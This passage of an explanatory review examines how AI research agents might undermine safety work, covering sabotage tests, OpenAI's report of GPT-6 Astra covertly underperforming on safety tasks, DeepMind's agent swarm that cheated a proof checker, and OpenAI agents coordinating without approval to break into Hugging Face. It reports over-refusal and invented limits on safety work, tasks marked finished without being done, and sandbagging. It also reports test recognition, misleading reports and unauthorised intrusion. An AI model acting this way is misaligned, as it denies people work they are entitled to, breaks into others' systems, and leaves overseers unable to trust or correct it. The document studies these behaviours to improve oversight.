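In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found a related effect without any training. They arranged six instances of a small Qwen model in a chain and told the first to spread its love of a particular number. They chose numbers that also made the model more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. Agents further along the chain then named that animal more often than usual, even in runs where no message mentioned it, which were the only runs counted. The effect weakened with each step. Conversations about random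 numbers could also make the agents name the animal more often, so only part of the increase came from the link between the chosen number and the animal. These links differ from model to model, which again makes copies of a model more susceptible to each other than unrelated models are.

None of this is collusion, because the models don't cooperate. In Simmons's story, one prisoner intends to send the other a message, and the other knows how to read it. In these experiments, the teacher only continues a list of numbers, and training changes the student without the student decoding anything. This happens whether or not either model has any aim that involves the other. The first agent in Weckbecker and colleagues' chain did try to spread something, but it was promoting the number, and it did so openly.

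Subliminal learning is better understood as a possible source of correlated failure. If research instances generate training data for the next model, they could pass on an undesirable trait even if reviewers find nothing wrong with the data. Anderson raises the possibility that a company could filter records of past misbehaviour out of its training data without removing their influence on the models that write new data. By contrast, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied harmful beliefs that spread through open persuasion, which left visible content that a filter could look for.

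### Whether agents hide signals unprompted

Models can hide messages when asked to. Rose and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Motwani and colleagues in which leading models concealed information in natural-sounding text, and the blackjack agents invented a new code for each of 20 games. But the blackjack agents had a private channel where they could agree on each code. Research instances would have to agree on a code where the company might see them, or each guess the same code independently.

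There is much less evidence that agents send hidden signals without being asked. Mohsin and Rahman mention three examples of unrequested collusion: among AI traders, among agents reviewing each other's work, and in a 2024 training experiment by Mathew and colleagues. Only the last involved hidden messages, and the training had put the agents under pressure from an overseer. In the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, agents found unapproved places to communicate, but their messages were largely readable.

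Successful hidden signals would go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that agents don't use them. Agents have also had little reason to use them, because people read so few transcripts that they may miss even a plainly worded message.

That could change as companies train agents to work in groups. Anderson expects limits on message length to make messages harder for people to read, even if the agents have nothing to hide. He also warns that agents may learn to collude more subtly if a company uses a model to detect and penalise collusion during training while collusion still earns high rewards. Mathew and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents could do this through hidden messages.

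## Tests for sabotage and deliberate underperformance in safety research

A single agent can spoil safety research, without a partner or hidden messages, by deliberately doing an experiment worse than it could. Its overseers may not notice, because experiments done in good faith often fail too.

Suppose a company has an agent test training methods that might make a model less deceptive, and half of the methods work. A careful test detects a working method 80% of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time. If the agent reports that a method had no effect, there is a 17% chance that it works. Now suppose the agent makes less effort and detects only 30% of the working methods. The chance that a rejected method works rises to 42%, but each report looks the same. Counting the rejections wouldn't help much to detect the reduced effort. A careful agent rejects about six methods in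 ten and the one making less effort rejects about eight, but a careful agent will reject eight or more out of ten about 13% of the time by chance.

Each choice behind a weak test can look sensible on its own. Competent researchers disagree about how much data to use, which measurements matter and when to give up on an idea, and there is usually no known correct answer to check against. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives three reasons why oversight gets harder near the limits of human knowledge: experts disagree, overseers make systematic errors, and checking takes specialists' time or expensive experiments.

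Systematic errors are probably the worst of these, because extra reviewers can't average them out and a model can learn to exploit them. If a model can predict how far reviewers' scores will differ from the scores the work deserves, it can earn high scores in training for work that only looks right. It could learn to do this without any aim of harming safety research.

### Judging the work or the worker

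In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, divides research into three kinds by how people judge it. For some research, they only have to check whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can't rely on experiments or proofs and mostly have to think about whether an argument is right.

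Many tasks in capabilities research have a numerical measure of progress. Much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of judging, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. He is less optimistic about automating conceptual alignment research, because philosophy has produced much less agreement and clear progress. He would automate the empirical work first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. This order seems sensible, though a half-hearted test of training methods is also empirical research, and reviewers could easily misjudge it.

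An evaluator can examine a piece of research or the process that produced it, including the AI that did the work. People can read the research themselves or have other models help them, but Carlsmith thinks this help probably has a limit. He finds it hard to imagine, for example, ordinary online workers using it to evaluate new research in string theory. To evaluate the process, people can look inside the model or study its behaviour on tasks they can check, and then predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. Carlsmith thinks studying behaviour can be extremely powerful, even without much understanding of a model's internals, as long as the model isn't scheming (secretly working to gain power).

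Evaluators need higher standards if the model might be scheming. Such a model might do good work in chemistry and bad work in alignment, so its performance in other fields becomes a poor guide to its alignment research. It might also hold back good research, and reviewers who can reliably tell good work from bad would still not know that the model could have done better. Carlsmith considers it quite scary to rely on research from a scheming model, and thinks doing so would probably require strong methods for judging the research itself. Companies therefore have good reason to test whether a model tends to sabotage alignment research before they depend on it for that work.

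### The UK institute's sabotage tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for this tendency in four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave each model the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers could read the Claude models' written reasoning in full, but not GPT-5's.

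The company and its research were simulated. Souly and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model tests another by playing the user and making up the results of the other's actions. Sonnet 4.5 tested all four models, including itself. If the model under test refused or said it suspected a test, Sonnet could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. To make the setting more realistic, Souly and colleagues built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as the company might use it internally.

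In every scenario, the tested model had to help improve, change or monitor an AI model. Souly and colleagues expected it to dislike the aims of the safety tasks, judging by how earlier versions had reacted. These aims included making a model less inclined to preserve itself, changing its values, and stopping it from reporting wrongdoing when there was none. The general tasks had ordinary aims, such as better mathematics or fewer errors in using tools. The tested model might have to write training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitor. It talked with a user in some runs and worked alone in others.

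Souly and colleagues also varied what they call the replacement threat. When the threat was present, the model doing the research had the same name as the model the research would change. When they removed it, the research concerned an "experimental candidate model" instead. They compared five conditions.

| Condition | Aim of the research | Model it would change | Evaluator told to find misalignment |
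|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Safety | Itself | Yes |
| Safety research, no threat | Safety | Another | Yes |
| General research | General | Itself | Yes |
| General research, no pressure | General | Itself | No |
| General research, no pressure, no threat | General | Another | No |

They added the conditions without pressure because Sonnet, when told to look for misalignment, sometimes turned a harmless task into a dubious one. For instance, it might turn a mathematics project into one about doing students' homework for them.

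Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A grader model, given notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each scenario, checked every transcript and flagged a small share. People read a subset of the flagged transcripts and found only false alarms. In most, the model had made a less than ideal choice but given reasonable grounds for it. Souly and colleagues' best guess is that the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

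This is decent evidence that the four models did not readily commit obvious sabotage, even when the work might change them. It is weaker evidence about subtle sabotage. Souly and colleagues had no real case of sabotage to tune the grader on, so they couldn't measure how much it missed, and the human readers concentrated on what it had flagged. Human readers can't be relied on to catch subtle sabotage either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors did little better than chance (AUROC 0.59) at telling sabotaged safety research from sound research.

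### Refusing openly

The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, and they refused safety tasks much more often than general ones. Opus 4.1 refused far less, and GPT-5 did not show similar refusals. A refusal isn't sabotage, because the supervisor knows the work hasn't been done and can give it to someone else.

The two models gave several reasons for refusing. Sometimes they objected to the aim, arguing for instance that a model should be able to report wrongdoing when it thinks this is right. At other times they objected to taking part in their own training, or wanted people to approve a change that would affect many users. Removing the threat of replacement did not change the overall refusal rate, which suggests that self-interest was not the main cause.

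Souly and colleagues also had models refuse to help with their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format their scenario descriptions because the research involved deception. In another project, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that a model under test would claim to be in real use. Sonnet agreed only after the researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 refused even then.

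Refusals were less clear when the models worked alone. Both models often marked a task as finished without attempting it, and occasionally began the work after two or three automatic reminders. A supervisor who looked only at the list of finished tasks might mistake such a refusal for completed work.

### A model that did less without saying so

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less than it could on safety research without telling the user, which OpenAI calls covert underperformance. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, gives a detailed account. Staff had noticed in August that Astra was adding unnecessary preconditions to safety tasks and abandoning solutions that worked. Astra also reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms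 on Safety Research Tasks*. One researcher using Astra to evaluate sabotage by AI models got nowhere for days, then made quick progress with a different model.

OpenAI tested for deliberate underperformance with pairs of coding tasks built from the same code. The tasks in each pair differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. OpenAI scored the models by the share of requirements they met on a hidden list. Astra met about 10% of the requirements when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same on both.

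This design avoids two of the problems that Souly and colleagues faced. The technical work is the same, so harder safety tasks can't explain the gap, and nobody has to recognise sabotage in a transcript. However, the comparison gives only an average, so it can't identify the runs in which Astra deliberately underperformed.

OpenAI then recalculated the six-point gap with some of the runs removed. The gap was still 5 points without the runs where Astra openly refused. Removing those where its written reasoning stated an intention to hide its reduced help lowered the gap only to 4.7. But when OpenAI also removed every run where the reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75. The doubts may have caused Astra to do less, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because removing those runs may also have changed the mix of tasks.

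OpenAI also examined how Astra behaved when its own staff used it for everyday work.

| What Astra did | Safety and alignment requests | Ordinary capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed an ethical concern in its reasoning | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Openly refused | 1.63% | 0.56% |
| Decided in its reasoning to help less without telling the user | 0.25% | 0.11% |

Open refusals were more than six times as common as stated decisions to hold back secretly. The true rate of covert underperformance is probably higher than 0.25%, because this figure counts only decisions Astra wrote down. In most of the sessions that first worried the staff, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision of this kind, and OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

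### Caution or sabotage

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to conceal its abilities, influence decisions about its release or strategically obstruct safety research. OpenAI's Marcus Williams suggests the simpler explanation that Astra finds the tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits this explanation. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra might have had other motives it did not write down.

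Others took the finding more seriously. thezvi writes that silently sabotaging safety research is perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks such surprises are a sign that developers don't understand their models and should back off from letting them improve themselves.

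Astra's motive matters for predicting what it would do in other situations, but not for the research it has already affected. An overcautious agent and a hostile one can both lead a company to drop a training method that works. An agent that decides to help less and hides the decision is sandbagging. If it also presents the result as its proper work, it commits sabotage, even if it means well. Among many copies, the failure would also be correlated. If a company gave all its safety research to Astra, every project would slow down, and the company might conclude that the problems were harder than they are.

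Training seems to have produced the behaviour. The gap between the two versions of the tasks was close to zero early in reinforcement learning, the stage where a model learns from rewards, and grew to six points. In certain tests, one of the models that assigned the rewards rated covert underperformance more favourably than either refusing the task or doing it in full. OpenAI also found a set of training examples that made models more likely to invent limits on what they were allowed to do. When OpenAI subtracted the changes these examples had made to Astra's weights, the gap disappeared. OpenAI hasn't established that either the reward model or the training examples caused the behaviour.

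Williams warns that misalignment might get harder to detect as companies reduce its visible forms. Penalising refusals, which are one visible form, may make a model more helpful, but might also teach it to underperform deliberately without saying so.

### How much a clean test should reassure

Even a good test can miss something as rare as Astra's stated decisions. At a rate of 0.25%, a thousand independent runs still have an 8% chance of containing no case. Long projects may also bring out behaviour that short tests don't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures.

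A larger problem is that a model may behave well because it suspects a test. Souly and colleagues tested whether models could tell the simulations from transcripts of the researchers' own staff using Claude Code. The models could barely do so when the simulated tasks were ordinary. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios much more reliably, often because the tasks seemed unusually sensitive.

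Some models also raised the possibility of a test without being asked. Across the scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, while the figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but its reasoning was hidden. After mentioning a test, the models often went on to treat the situation as real. A model could also suspect a test without writing about it.

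Souly and colleagues point out that a sensitive task might make the model just as suspicious in real use, in which case its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if real tasks resemble the simulated ones in every respect that the model notices.

Suppose that a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would sabotage safety research when unobserved. Suppose too that such a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and gives itself away whenever it doesn't. If the model recognises the test with probability r, a clean result leaves the company with a probability of

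0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9)

that the model is a saboteur. When r is 0.2, this is about 2%, so the test was well worth running. When r is 0.9, it is still about 9%. Repeating the test helps little if the model recognises every version by the same signs.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that this problem is growing. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives the results of the model's safety tests, describes examples of sandbagging. The card also reportedly describes the model reasoning about how it was being evaluated and then acting in ways that could undermine the assessment. When told to alter its written reasoning, Astra did so 60.9% of the time for reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The publication Transformer raises the possibility that Astra only pretends to be well behaved to pass OpenAI's tests.

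The same card also contains reassuring evidence. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as Sol. OpenAI adds that the findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, so they are mainly evidence of ability. It has seen no sign that Astra hides one line of reasoning inside another. But the paired coding tasks later showed that Astra did worse than Sol in one important respect, so a particular kind of misbehaviour can become more common even when total warnings fall.

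In November, OpenAI released the successor models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Their system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the old one. Both new models performed about as well as the old Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. These omissions are a particular problem in research, where a reviewer may have little besides the report to judge the work by.

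Souly and colleagues tested each model with a simulated user and no other research agents. An instance that would never risk sabotage when working alone might risk it if it expected a copy of itself to check its work. Neither their results nor OpenAI's paired tasks seem to provide evidence about this.

### Automated researchers that did improve safety

Models have also done useful safety research under close supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), instances of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, power seeking, and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the small model for about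 half an hour, and received a score.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a benchmark from 60% to 80% therefore scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. A method that scores 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring a difficult benchmark. They also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

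For all ten faults, the agents' best method improved results on an extra benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always appeared in simulated conversations used to test for the fault. These are real reductions in measured faults, although the models still had room to improve.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. For each fault, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers, because the people had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky.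 Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

These results are evidence against a strong tendency in Opus 4.8 to sabotage safety research whenever it gets the chance, but much weaker evidence that it was always doing its best. Nobody knows how good a method the agents could have found, so modest sandbagging would have gone unnoticed. Unlike OpenAI, Chen and colleagues had no matching set of capabilities tasks for comparison. Claude also had little obvious stake in the outcome, because the small models came from other developers.

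The agents were doing what Carlsmith describes as making a number go up, which is the easiest kind of work to evaluate. People had already chosen what to measure, and that choice mattered a great deal, because when the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that agents have no target when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

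In a further experiment, which came closer to a model working on its own successor, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model from the same company. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an alignment test covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made the model more likely to recognise tests, since that might have raised the score without making the model safer.

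Chen and colleagues identified cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it tried to get around the ban on imitating the benchmarks or to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating. This differs from covert underperformance because the agents were trying to raise their scores, but a few were willing to deceive a checker to do so.

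The checker was usually another instance of Opus 4.8. One instance had to approve each program before it ran, and another confirmed suspected cheating afterwards, so the experiment also used untrusted monitoring. The system caught cheating, which shows that copies don't always cover for one another. But if the copies shared a blind spot, the true rate of cheating would be above 2.4%. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

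The agents also took similar approaches to their research, using the same basic method in 98% of their attempts to reduce sycophancy and 95% of their attempts to reduce power seeking. They shared their results on a forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in one run, the share of the possible improvement in sycophancy that the agents achieved fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This was only one run, but it suggests that following Drexler's advice to limit communication between copies could make their research less effective.

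## Case report: a hundred research agents that cheated and reported cheating

Chen and colleagues' agents shared a forum and rarely cheated. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues. Cheating spread through a larger group of agents in less than half an hour, and about a quarter of them objected, although nobody had asked them to watch one another. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to test for cheating.

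Paglieri and colleagues ran 100 instances of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the technology site tbreak, the instances had the same weights and core instructions, but each was randomly assigned its own mathematical persona. They acted as researchers at a conference and had 71 problems to solve, ranging from easy exercises to open conjectures. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

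The agents could post on a public message board, send each other direct messages, and read a shared library. Whenever a proof passed the automatic checker, the system added it to the library. The agents could also report bugs and grievances through a feedback channel. The instructions told them to collaborate and forbade cheating, warning that the checker would detect any attempt and give no credit for it.

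Two features of the design undermined these instructions. The checker was lightweight and did not fully test whether a proof established the intended statement (Kumari 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). Also, the first agent to get a proof accepted claimed that problem permanently, so agents that were supposed to collaborate were also racing each other.

### How the cheating spread

In the first documented run, the agents started at 11:18 and had honestly solved 37 problems by 12:15. One agent then found a fault in the checker that let false proofs pass. That agent's accepted proofs went into the library, where other agents learned the method. Some agents also passed it on in direct messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

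An overseer watching the totals might have become suspicious, because the group solved the first 37 problems in 57 minutes and then got through the rest, including the open conjectures, about twice as fast. Safety research would offer fewer such clues, because a false report that a training method works can look ordinary.

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
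|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban and cheated |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working and never noticed |

The 14% cheating rate in the headlines makes the agents look more honest than they were, because most of them didn't know about the cheating and so never had to choose whether to join in. Of the 38 that knew, 14 (37%) took part.

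The converts' notes give some idea of why they changed sides. One decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", since other agents' false proofs kept passing. Another wrote of an ethical dilemma, then cheated faster as the problems ran out. A third tried to compete by doing honest mathematics until cheaters had taken too many of the problems it was working on. They had started to treat whatever the checker accepted as the real rules, much as Luo and colleagues' reviewers relaxed a rule that kept losing them points.

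Controlled experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School support this explanation. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026) reports that Vaid gave coding agents a faulty automatic test. They could report the fault but were told not to get around the test. In one experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rules, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. In another, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still broke the rules even though a reviewing model rejected almost every improper solution.

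Examples may influence agents more than arguments do. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa) describes a test by the security company Check Point in which an agent needed a file from a folder it wasn't allowed to open. The agent could read messages from ten scripted teammates. When the teammates argued for breaking the rule, violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. Violations rose from 44% when no teammates changed course to 98% when eight did. Check Point had tuned the task so that the agent would already break the rule about half the time, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere. In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave its teammates' behaviour as a reason. An overseer therefore can't count on agents to explain themselves as openly as DeepMind's converts did.

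### The agents that objected

One whistleblower, which the paper calls prover-beta, found the false proofs in the library after it lost a hard problem. It alerted three other agents, filed formal bug reports, and stopped work until someone restored the system's integrity. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the fault in a private test but didn't exploit it. It posted a warning on the public board, reported the fault, and left the simulation. Others demanded that the organisers take away the cheats' credit and reopen the problems.

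Some whistleblowers only told other agents not to cheat, so the number that complained to the organisers may be well below 24. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 472* that some of the converts to cheating also sent in technical reports proposing repairs, so reporting the fault was not always a sign of honesty.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that "auditing" is usually a better word than "whistleblowing" for reports by machines, because their designers don't build them to recognise that their work might be illegal or unethical. DeepMind's agents are harder to classify because nobody had assigned them to audit anything, and they recognised that others were breaking a rule.

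The honest agents may have objected partly out of rivalry. Each false proof took a problem away from them, so they had something to gain by exposing it, as the theory predicts for identical instances that each pursue their own score. Rivalry doesn't easily explain why some agents stopped work or left, since they gave up any chance of further credit. But if rivalry was a large part of why the agents objected, copies that all wanted the same false result would be much less likely to report one another.

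The agents might also have objected because they suspected a test. One whistleblower guessed, apparently wrongly, that the organisers had planted the open problems to see whether agents would cheat.

Agents in other experiments have been less willing to report wrongdoing. Rivasseau and Fung's *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 recent models in a scenario where evidence of fraud and harm threatened a company's profits, and most chose to suppress it. DeepMind's whistleblowers had an easier choice, because they were defending a rule in their own instructions. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) covers research led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on models that protect other models instead of flagging their failures. Critics think those results may reflect the experiment's design more than any real tendency to cooperate.

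### Complaints that nobody read

The agents believed that the feedback channel led to the organisers, but nobody read their complaints until Paglieri and colleagues did so after the run. The agents had no way to remove false proofs, reopen problems or penalise cheats, so their objections did not stop the cheating. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

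A person reading the complaints as they arrived would have had less than half an hour to step in. Safety research often allows more time, because a company may not act on a result for days or weeks. A complaint that comes too late to stop the cheating can still keep a false result from influencing a decision to release a model, if someone reads it before the decision.

Someone also has to work out which reports are true. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests rewarding agents for reports that a person or an automated overseer has verified. This might encourage useful reports, but it could also produce large numbers of speculative ones, which would be a problem for a company with thousands of agents. DeepMind's whistleblowers were right about the fault, but we can't learn much from their case about how often agents would accuse honest colleagues.

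### Whether the division makes copies safer

DeepMind's agents show that copies with the same weights don't always make the same choice. They had different personas and, by the time they discovered the cheating, different experiences. For example, some had just lost a problem to a cheat. Chance probably contributed too.

A division like this could make copies more useful as checkers. If a company had picked a checker for one cheat's proof at random from the other 37 agents that knew about the cheating, it would have picked another cheat 35% of the time, since 13 of the 37 were cheats. Three checkers picked this way would all have been cheats only about 4% of the time. The extra checkers would help only if a single objection were enough to block the proof, and in the actual run 24 agents objected without blocking anything.

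Vaid's results suggest that copies won't always divide so evenly. If checkers broke the rules independently at the 94% rate in his experiment, three of them would all do so 83% of the time. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted shortcut. So a company can't assume that its own model would split as Gemini did. These agents also had no hidden aim in common, and sharing one might make copies behave much more alike.

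The Next Web and tbreak report that the split between cheats, converts and whistleblowers recurred in independent runs, so the first run is unlikely to have been a fluke. The proportions could still vary, and might change with the size of the group. Quadir, of City St George's in London, describes research in which groups of the same model doing the same task reached opposite outcomes only because one group was larger. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after he planted one violation, but warnings from rule-following agents limited the spread.

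The agents in this case cheated openly. Their false proofs were in a library that every agent could read, and a mathematician can recheck a Lean proof at any time. If an agent sabotaged a safety experiment by choosing a slightly worse measurement, other agents would have much less evidence to find, even if they were willing to report it.

### Keeping the channels open

The message board, direct messages and library helped the cheating spread, but they also let other agents discover it and warn each other. Paglieri and colleagues therefore argue against cutting off communication. They expect agents without approved channels to build unmonitored ones, and they recommend channels that are useful to the agents and easy for people to monitor. The Indian Express contrasts the DeepMind run with the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board that METR's *Brief independent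 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls unsanctioned.

The argument is plausible, but the DeepMind experiment doesn't test it, because every agent had the same channels. The Next Web goes further and claims that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating. The agent that found the fault could still have cheated without communication, but the others would have had to find the fault themselves, so the cheating would probably have spread more slowly. A company could also keep the message board and restrict only the library. This would fit Check Point's finding that arguments for breaking a rule did less harm than examples.

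Clark, who co-founded DeepMind's competitor Anthropic, also sees some promise in open channels, because people can monitor them for deception and perhaps intervene. This helps most while agents write openly. If agents learned to hide their messages, an approved channel would still be better than an unknown one, but people would learn less from reading it.

### Lessons from shared fisheries and forests

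Paglieri and colleagues also propose that groups of agents should help set and enforce their own rules. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage commons, which are shared resources that anyone can damage, such as fisheries and forests. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) explains that many communities had managed their commons successfully for a long time, so Ostrom thought other theorists' models of a "tragedy of the commons", in which each user takes too much and the resource collapses, could lead to bad policy.

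In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom identified eight principles that these communities tended to follow. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) describes several that also apply to the DeepMind agents and their library.

| Ostrom's principle | What the DeepMind agents had |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who can use or add to the resource | A library open to any proof that passed the checker |
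| A say in the rules for those they affect | Rules that the organisers alone had set |
| Monitoring | Full view of accepted proofs, but nobody reading complaints |
| Penalties that match the seriousness of the violation | No penalties except the checker's rejections |
| An accessible way to settle disputes | No way to challenge another agent's proof |

A village might require extra work from someone who skips a turn at maintenance, or ban a thief from using the resource for a season. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes similar escalating penalties for agents that damage a shared knowledge base: a warning, limits on activity, loss of privileges, and finally a ban. An agent that doesn't remember its earlier penalties may not learn from them, but a limit or a ban still reduces the harm it can do. Such restrictions partly avoid the problem of having to find a reward or punishment that matters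 to a model.

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that penalties can grow with each violation but fade over time, so that an agent can recover from one mistake. Such leniency would have done harm in DeepMind's case, where the 14 agents that cheated produced 34 false solutions, an average of only 2.4 each. If each had received only a warning for its first offence, up to 14 false solutions would have stayed in place. Removing a false proof at once would matter more than punishing the agent that submitted it.

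Agents might also punish the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had models play a game in which each player can contribute to a common fund and then pay to penalise others. Penalties often help people cooperate in such games, but they did not help the models. Players that contributed more received more punishment, and penalised free riders retaliated. A program converted the models' written decisions into numbers, which may have introduced some errors. Still, the result is a reason not to let agents punish one another unless a person can hear appeals.

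Self-government also depends on how many agents are honest. Among DeepMind's agents that knew about the cheating, the objectors outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14, so they would have won a vote. If most instances of an untrusted model wanted a false result, the same rules would let them remove honest work and penalise whoever objected.

*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a design that would leave more control with people. Agents would keep private memories, and information would enter the shared memory only after meeting a standard of evidence, with a record of its origin and of any disagreement. A person or an agreed procedure would settle disputes. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about good design, but it directly addresses the weakness in DeepMind's library. The drawback is speed, since a person approving every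 proof during the honest part of the run would have had about a minute and a half for each.

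## Case reports: unsanctioned coordination among OpenAI and Anthropic agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had set to work separately made their own message board, whereas DeepMind had given its agents one and told them to collaborate. About 700 of the OpenAI agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI published its own account of the incident and let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises investigating the agents' behaviour.

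OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a particular flaw in a piece of software to break into it. About 1,200 of the agents found one another through a shared software service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, according to METR. They used exposed passwords and previously unknown security flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems and copy private data. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

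### A test that many agents could not pass

The main message board began when one agent got stuck. It had worked out that its assigned flaw could not produce the answer, noticed that other agents were using the same service, and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many of the agents were excited to discover the board, and one wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning.

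ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Part of the reason may be that stuck agents kept going for longer, since OpenAI found that agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join the board.

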